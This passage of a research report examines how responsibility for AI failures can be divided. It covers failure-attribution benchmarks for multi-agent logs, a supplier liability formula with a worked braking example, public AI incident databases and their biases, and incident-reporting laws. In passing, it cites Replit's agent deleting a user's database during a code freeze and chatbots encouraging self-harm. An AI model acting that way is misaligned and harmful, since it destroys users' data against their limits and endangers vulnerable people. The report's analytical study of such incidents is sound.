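The rows are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they used only about half of the logs, so each hand-crafted log counts for 3.6 percentage points. In November, Luo and colleagues reported step accuracy 1.84% to 3.26% above that of the best earlier method on Who&When and a second benchmark with longer logs. The best methods can now usually identify the responsible agent, but on long logs they still get the exact step wrong more often than right.

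Audita loses its advantage on this test because nobody can rerun the Who&When logs and they have no signatures. With only the logs to read, it named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while the same language model used as an ordinary judge did so 41% to 51% of the time.

The benchmark also uses a narrower test of responsibility than a court or an investigator would. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several errors qualify, the correct answer is the earliest. In the four-failure model of Tempe, that rule would select one of Uber's engineering decisions and leave out the operator, whom the NTSB put first. Like the but-for test, the rule identifies no decisive error when either of two errors alone would have ruined the task. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through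 the decisive error but was not the agent labeled responsible.

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a method that found the exact step in 90.9% of failures with a planted error, but in only 27.1% of natural ones. Part of that gap could come from the training data, which had 6,257 planted failures and 218 natural ones. The log can also reveal which step was planted. In one part of Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with planted errors, Guo and colleagues found that the log kept a copy of each original instruction. In 636 of 811 runs, the only step that differed from its copy was the planted error. They removed the copies before testing. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out that benchmark's single-agent failures because methods already solve nearly all of them.

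Planting errors is useful because the researchers then know the right answer. But high scores on planted errors, including Audita's, are weak evidence of how well a system would do on accidents in which nobody knows the right answer.

### A liability formula for component suppliers

Aryan and colleagues consider a car manufacturer that has paid the victims of a crash and wants to recover some of the money from the companies that supplied faulty parts. Each part has a specification, which states what it should output for a given input. Their method replaces a faulty part with one that meets its specification and calculates how far the whole system moves away from failure.

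The example is an emergency braking system with three parts. A speedometer measures speed, a radar measures how close an obstacle is (as 1 divided by the distance), and a control unit multiplies the two readings and adds a constant to set the braking force. The brakes cannot tolerate a force of 250 or more.

In the simplest version, the speed, the closeness and the constant are all 10, so the force should be 10 × 10 + 10 = 110. But the speedometer and the radar each read 10 too high, and the control unit adds an extra 10. The actual force is 20 × 20 + 10 + 10 = 420, which is 170 over the limit. Replacing either the speedometer or the radar reduces the force to 220, which is safe, but replacing the control unit only reduces it to 410. Under the formula, the suppliers of the speedometer and the radar therefore each pay half, and the control unit's supplier pays nothing, although its part was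 also faulty.

A second version allows for tolerances. The speed and the closeness are both 14 and the constant is 12. The speedometer reads 19 when its specification allows at most 15, and the radar reads 16 when it should read at most 14.5. The control unit adds 10 when it may add at most 1. The force is 19 × 16 + 12 + 10 = 326, which is 76 over the limit. The method moves each faulty output to the nearest value its specification allows:

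| Parts corrected | Force | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer | 262 | 12 |
| Radar | 297.5 | 47.5 |
| Control unit | 317 | 67 |
| Speedometer and radar | 239.5 | 0 |
| Speedometer and control unit | 253 | 3 |
| Radar and control unit | 288.5 | 38.5 |

No single correction is enough, and correcting the speedometer and the radar is the only pair of corrections that is, so these two together are the cause. To measure the speedometer's contribution, the method first corrects the radar, which leaves the force 47.5 over the limit, and then corrects the speedometer, which removes that excess. Correcting the radar after the speedometer removes 12. Dividing each figure by their sum, 59.5, gives the speedometer's supplier 80% of the cost and the radar's supplier 20%. (Aryan and colleagues print 46.5 instead of 47.5, which hardly changes the result.) If a part belongs to several such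 groups, the method averages its effect over all of them.

The control unit is narrowly excluded from responsibility because correcting it along with the speedometer still leaves the force 3 over the limit. The next table, calculated as an illustration, shows what happens if the limit is 255 instead of 250. It also gives the Shapley value of each correction, based on how much it reduces the amount over the limit.

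| Limit | Method | Speedometer | Radar | Control unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Supplier formula | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| 250 | Shapley value | 69.4% | 22.7% | 7.9% |
| 255 | Supplier formula | 78.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 255 | Shapley value | 70.3% | 21.7% | 8.0% |

A 2% change in the limit halves the radar supplier's share of responsibility and gives the control unit's supplier an equal share. The Shapley value barely changes, because it also counts corrections that help without ending the failure.

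The supplier formula's main advantage over the Shapley value is that it is much quicker to calculate for systems with many parts. Aryan and colleagues compared the two on thousands of randomly generated systems with 5 to 14 parts. When they considered groups of up to three parts, the methods differed substantially in at most about 7% of cases, but they counted a difference as substantial only if the gaps between the parties' shares added up to more than 40 percentage points. The gaps at a limit of 250 in the table add up to about 21 points, so they would not count, though they would matter to a supplier facing a claim for millions. The random systems were also linear, unlike the braking system, which multiplies two readings.

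The formula is related to Sander Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's formal definition of harm. They measure the harm an event does to someone by how much better the outcome would have been otherwise, but count improvements only up to a default level. Without that limit, failing to give someone a present would count as harming them. Aryan and colleagues prove that if one faulty part was a cause by itself, its liability is proportional to the harm it did. They measure the loss by the distance into failure and use no default level, because the specification already defines what the part should have done.

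### Why a contract suits the method

A manufacturer and its suppliers can use a contract to settle the questions that made other calculations in this field easy to dispute. In the hiring example, the software vendor's share depended on what the modeller thought each party should have done instead. With a specification, the parties agree on that before anything goes wrong. The contract can also list the parts, fix the limit at 250 or 255, and name the formula. When they sign, the suppliers don't know whose part will fail, so they have less reason to bargain for a formula that favours them.

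The method also suits companies that want to keep their designs secret, because it uses only the output each part gives for a particular input. A supplier can provide a test unit without revealing how it works.

The supplier formula assigns no responsibility to a part that met its written specification. Niu and colleagues use a more demanding standard. They compare each vehicle's behaviour with the safest available action, so a driver who broke no rule can still receive a share of responsibility.

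This becomes a weakness when the specification is wrong. Aryan and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as the kind of failure they mean. But if a specification had required Uber's one-second delay before hard braking, a braking program that waited would carry no liability. Between a manufacturer and its suppliers, that is reasonable, because whoever ordered the delay should pay for it. It would be a poor way to decide what the manufacturer owes a victim, and the contract would not bind the victim. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work.

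Language models are harder to specify than radars because a radar's correct output is a number within a tolerance, while a coding agent can respond acceptably to a request in countless ways. There is also no nearest acceptable text to replace a bad one. Replit and its model supplier could still agree on narrow rules, such as never issuing a command that deletes data during a freeze. An engineer could then block that one command, rerun the session and see whether the database survived. The formula would help the two companies divide the cost, but it could not set Lemkin's share, because he was a customer, not a component with a specification.

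## What public incident databases record

Audita and the supplier formula both need record-keeping that somebody set up before the accident. Most AI incidents leave no such records in public, and few lead to an official investigation like the one in Tempe. The main public evidence is news coverage, which several databases collect. Any calculation of shares of responsibility across hundreds of incidents would have to start with those databases.

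### Four databases

The AI Incident Database depends on people to submit news stories, court filings and other public documents. Its editors group all reports of one event into a single incident and write a description of about 500 characters. In March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Separate fields name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (who may be a user), whoever suffered the harm and the systems involved. If the sources don't identify the developer, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave the name out rather than guess from which products are most common.

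The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) automatically finds events through Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then writes a summary and adds labels such as the industry and the type of harm. On 5 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, but its entries show no field for the developer or deployer. Entries can also overlap. For example, two dated 4 December describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

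The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors and accepts submissions from the public. Its definition covers events that become public and cause or could cause harm. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that it contains more than 2,000 incidents. In 2022, when Turri and Dzombak compared the databases in *Why We Need to Know More*, the repository's field for the responsible parties was "Operator(s)".

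*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, covers only AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates to get 487 records. Each record needs a source and a quotation that supports it. Only 184 records involve actual harm, and many of the others describe attacks that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone. The registry names the vendor and classifies who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, and a person relying on its output acted in 36. In another 69, the AI system was the target. Kumar and colleagues marked this classification as debatable in 113 records. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

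These totals are not directly comparable. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three older databases, screened out OECD entries without actual harm and removed duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

### Taxonomies of cause

Some databases also classify why an incident happened. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical fault caused it to fail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the Tempe crash, they could record that the software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path, but not that Uber had removed the second operator, because that is not a technical fault.

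The causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies harms by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. The first distinction works better for scams than for crashes. In the Tempe crash, the operator and the software both failed, so an annotator who has to choose one omits information needed to measure each one's degree of responsibility.

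The AI Incident Database hosts both taxonomies, along with others that classify harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the core fields. The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a separate tracker that classifies the database's incidents with the causal taxonomy and gives a confidence rating for each.

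Another taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has a field for the "party responsible for AI system", which holds up to three names. Google appears there most often, in 19 incidents. The field does not weight the parties it lists, even though two companies named in the same incident could have contributed very unequally.

### What a calculation needs

The measures in this field need five kinds of information about an incident:

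1. **The events and their order.** In cases of pre-emption, the result depends on which cause took effect first.
2. **Each party's options.** A modeller has to know what each party could have done instead and, for some measures of blame, what it would have cost.
3. **What would have happened otherwise.** This covers each party's alternatives separately and in combination.
4. **Duties.** They help to decide which omissions count as causes and which alternative is a fair comparison.
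5. **What each party knew, or ought to have known, before the harm.**

The first three are enough for a degree of responsibility if nobody disputes which omissions to include. A degree of blame needs all five.

An ordinary entry in the OECD monitor shows how much information is usually missing. In Miaoli, Taiwan, a scammer sent AI-generated photos to an 81-year-old man and asked for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the images as AI-generated and stepped in before he lost anything. The monitor's software labelled this an incident, although the OECD reserves that word for actual harm. Since he lost no money, a modeller might use "he came close to paying" as the outcome. The table fills in the list using only the information in this entry.

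| Input | What the entry provides | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Events and order | The photos, the request for money and the intervention | When each step happened, and what else the scammer told him |
| Options | Nothing | Whether the image generator's developer could have blocked the photos, and whether anyone could have warned him earlier |
| What would have happened otherwise | Nothing | Whether he would have believed the scammer without the photos |
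| Duties | Nothing | What the law required of the developer and of the service that carried the messages |
| Knowledge | Bank staff and police recognised the images | Whether the developer knew that scammers used its product |

The entry does not name the developer or the product either. Even with those names, the third row would prevent a calculation. If the man would have ignored the scammer without the AI-generated photos, for example, the scammer's use of the image generator has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the scammer would otherwise have sent stolen photographs that worked just as well, the degree falls to 1/2, because the modeller also has to remove that fallback. In that case, the event might not pass the AI Incident Database's but-for test.

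A reporter could fill some of these blanks by interviewing the bank staff. A more detailed form would help less, because it can't supply facts that are missing from the sources. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to record how agents fail, but for 390 of the 487 records, their sources lack information about which safeguards were in place or how they performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record, including the one about Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database, where that access mattered most.

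Company filings can provide some evidence of what a party knew. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. In 45% of the incidents, a company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. This is evidence that the company could foresee harm of that general kind, but almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning that "our AI may produce inaccurate output" would be weak evidence of what an employer's software vendor knew about older applicants.

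The inference that a company didn't know about a risk because its filings left it out is weaker still. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies may well have known about the risks to society and left them out because they did not threaten profits.

### Whether known parties answer for the harm

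*From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database to examine whether developers and deployers respond once an incident is public. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of the incidents.

Editors had tagged a report as a response for only 48 incidents. The same company was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents in the database, but in 33% of those with responses. Neither party was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Richards, Benn and Zilka conclude that having identifiable responsible parties does not necessarily bring more accountability.

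The comparison between those groups is weaker than it looks. A third of the 48 incidents is 16, and a proportional share would have been about 22. Most of the tagged reports were also not responses from developers or deployers. For example, when deepfake nudes of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the 21 tagged reports covered parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. An unknown developer can't apologise, so the high figure for unknown parties reflects public anger rather than accountability.

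Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements by a developer or deployer, and none of the five gave enough technical detail for others to learn from. But editors' tags miss a lot. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract reported reactions from news articles and could classify them for 6,893 of 9,705 entries across three databases. Their categories are much broader and include lawsuits, denials and promises that nobody checked, so many of those reactions would not count as accountability either.

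Richards, Benn and Zilka found that some responses were attempts to shift blame. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said customers could tailor it to their practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* said a supplier had assured it that people wrote the articles that critics suspected were AI-generated. A modeller could use both statements, the first as evidence of the hospital's options and the second as evidence of what the publisher knew. But both come from parties with an interest in the result, and a database entry will often contain nothing to check them against.

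### One failure per incident

Jiao and colleagues' study of 1,331 incidents involving children comes closer to counting causes. They took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Coders recorded only the primary failure in each incident, defined as the most "proximal", or most directly implicated in the harm.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share |
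|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues report how often coders chose each failure, and they make no causal claims. Although they say that fixing technical faults falls to developers, their percentages do not show that developers bear 15% of the responsibility for harm to children.

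Recording a single code can leave out a contributing failure, as an example from Jiao and colleagues shows. A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The coders recorded a reliability failure, which points to the developer. But Jiao and colleagues also mention that no person had to confirm the alert before police responded, and they attribute the incident's severity to the procedure around the detector. If we assume for illustration that either a correct reading or a human check would have spared the student, each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas the single code attributes the incident entirely to the detector.

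Across many incidents, this can produce a large bias. Suppose 100 incidents each required both a developer's fault and a deployer's missing check, and coders judged the missing check to be the more immediate cause in 70 of them. The count would be 70 for deployers and 30 for developers, although neither contributed more than the other in any incident. If coders tend to pick whatever happened last, the count will be biased towards users and deployers, just as people often blame a human operator who is nearby. The Baltimore case shows that the bias can also go the other way.

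Coders also disagree about which failure to pick. On a sample of 150 incidents, Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on the kind of failure at 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. The coders had particular trouble telling a breach of social expectations from a breach of rules. Both belong to the first row of the table, so confusing them would not change the row's total, but it could change whether a company seems to have broken a legal duty.

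### What reaches the news

Selective recording of incidents can distort each party's share of responsibility even if every recorded incident is coded correctly. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Suppose famous developers were mainly responsible for 500 incidents and little-known deployers for another 500. If journalists cover 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, the database gets 100 incidents from the first and 25 from the second. Developers then seem mainly responsible for 80% of incidents instead of half.

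A few contributors who supply many of the records can have a similar effect. Richards, Benn and Zilka found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, and suspect that this reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. In the agent registry, 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm. When Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten websites that supplied the most, the share rose to 40%.

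News coverage also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted its monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage grew for some and fell for others. A party's share of recorded incidents could therefore rise because journalists had become more interested in its products, and it also rises when more people use them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how many people use the system and how often use leads to harm.

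Entries also vary widely in scale. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Several entries concerned one person each, while others described large numbers of users. An unweighted average of the entries would give a single conversation as much weight as a company's whole user base.

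This affects averages across incidents and the probabilities that a modeller might take from a database to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but not a degree of responsibility calculated for one well-documented incident. Kumar and colleagues note that effective safeguards seldom make the news. If a human check stops 95 of 100 false alarms from a weapons detector, a database may contain only the other five, and the check will seem to fail every time. A modeller who relied on those five would wrongly conclude that adding a check could not have helped in Baltimore.

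Hindsight can distort estimates of what a party should have known, because a later recall or verdict makes a danger look obvious. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to keep clear what people knew at each stage. If an entry mixes what a company knew at the time with what emerged later, estimates of the company's blame will be too high.

### Reports required by law

Mandatory reports could reduce the dependence on journalists. The table compares the three main laws. The European and Californian deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues. The New York details and the Californian start date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the European dates come from the Latvian central bank's page on the draft guidelines.

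| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State authorities | January 2026 |
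| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | 1 January 2027 |

The public will see little of this. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in any of the three laws to publish the reports. In the EU, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models also report to a different body, the AI Office, and nobody has to combine the two sets of reports. The people most likely to calculate shares across many incidents, such as academic researchers, would still depend on news coverage.

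The laws also cover few of the incidents in which blame is hard to divide. The two American laws concern events such as catastrophic harm, model theft that leads to injury, and loss of control that injures someone, so the loss of Lemkin's database would not qualify. European reports should be more useful for hiring software, because the EU AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk and counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents.

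For the incidents they cover, European reports could fill many of the blanks in the list. They trigger investigations, in which an authority may learn the order of events, the version of the system and the provider's test results. They will contain less information about deployers and users, because the provider writes them. If the European Commission keeps its proposed exclusion for unexpected user errors, the official records will omit some of the cases in which users contributed most, and any shares of responsibility calculated from those records will be too low for users.

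Providers can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Providers probably find it even harder to detect harm that emerges slowly or outside their systems, such as a pattern of rejected job applications.
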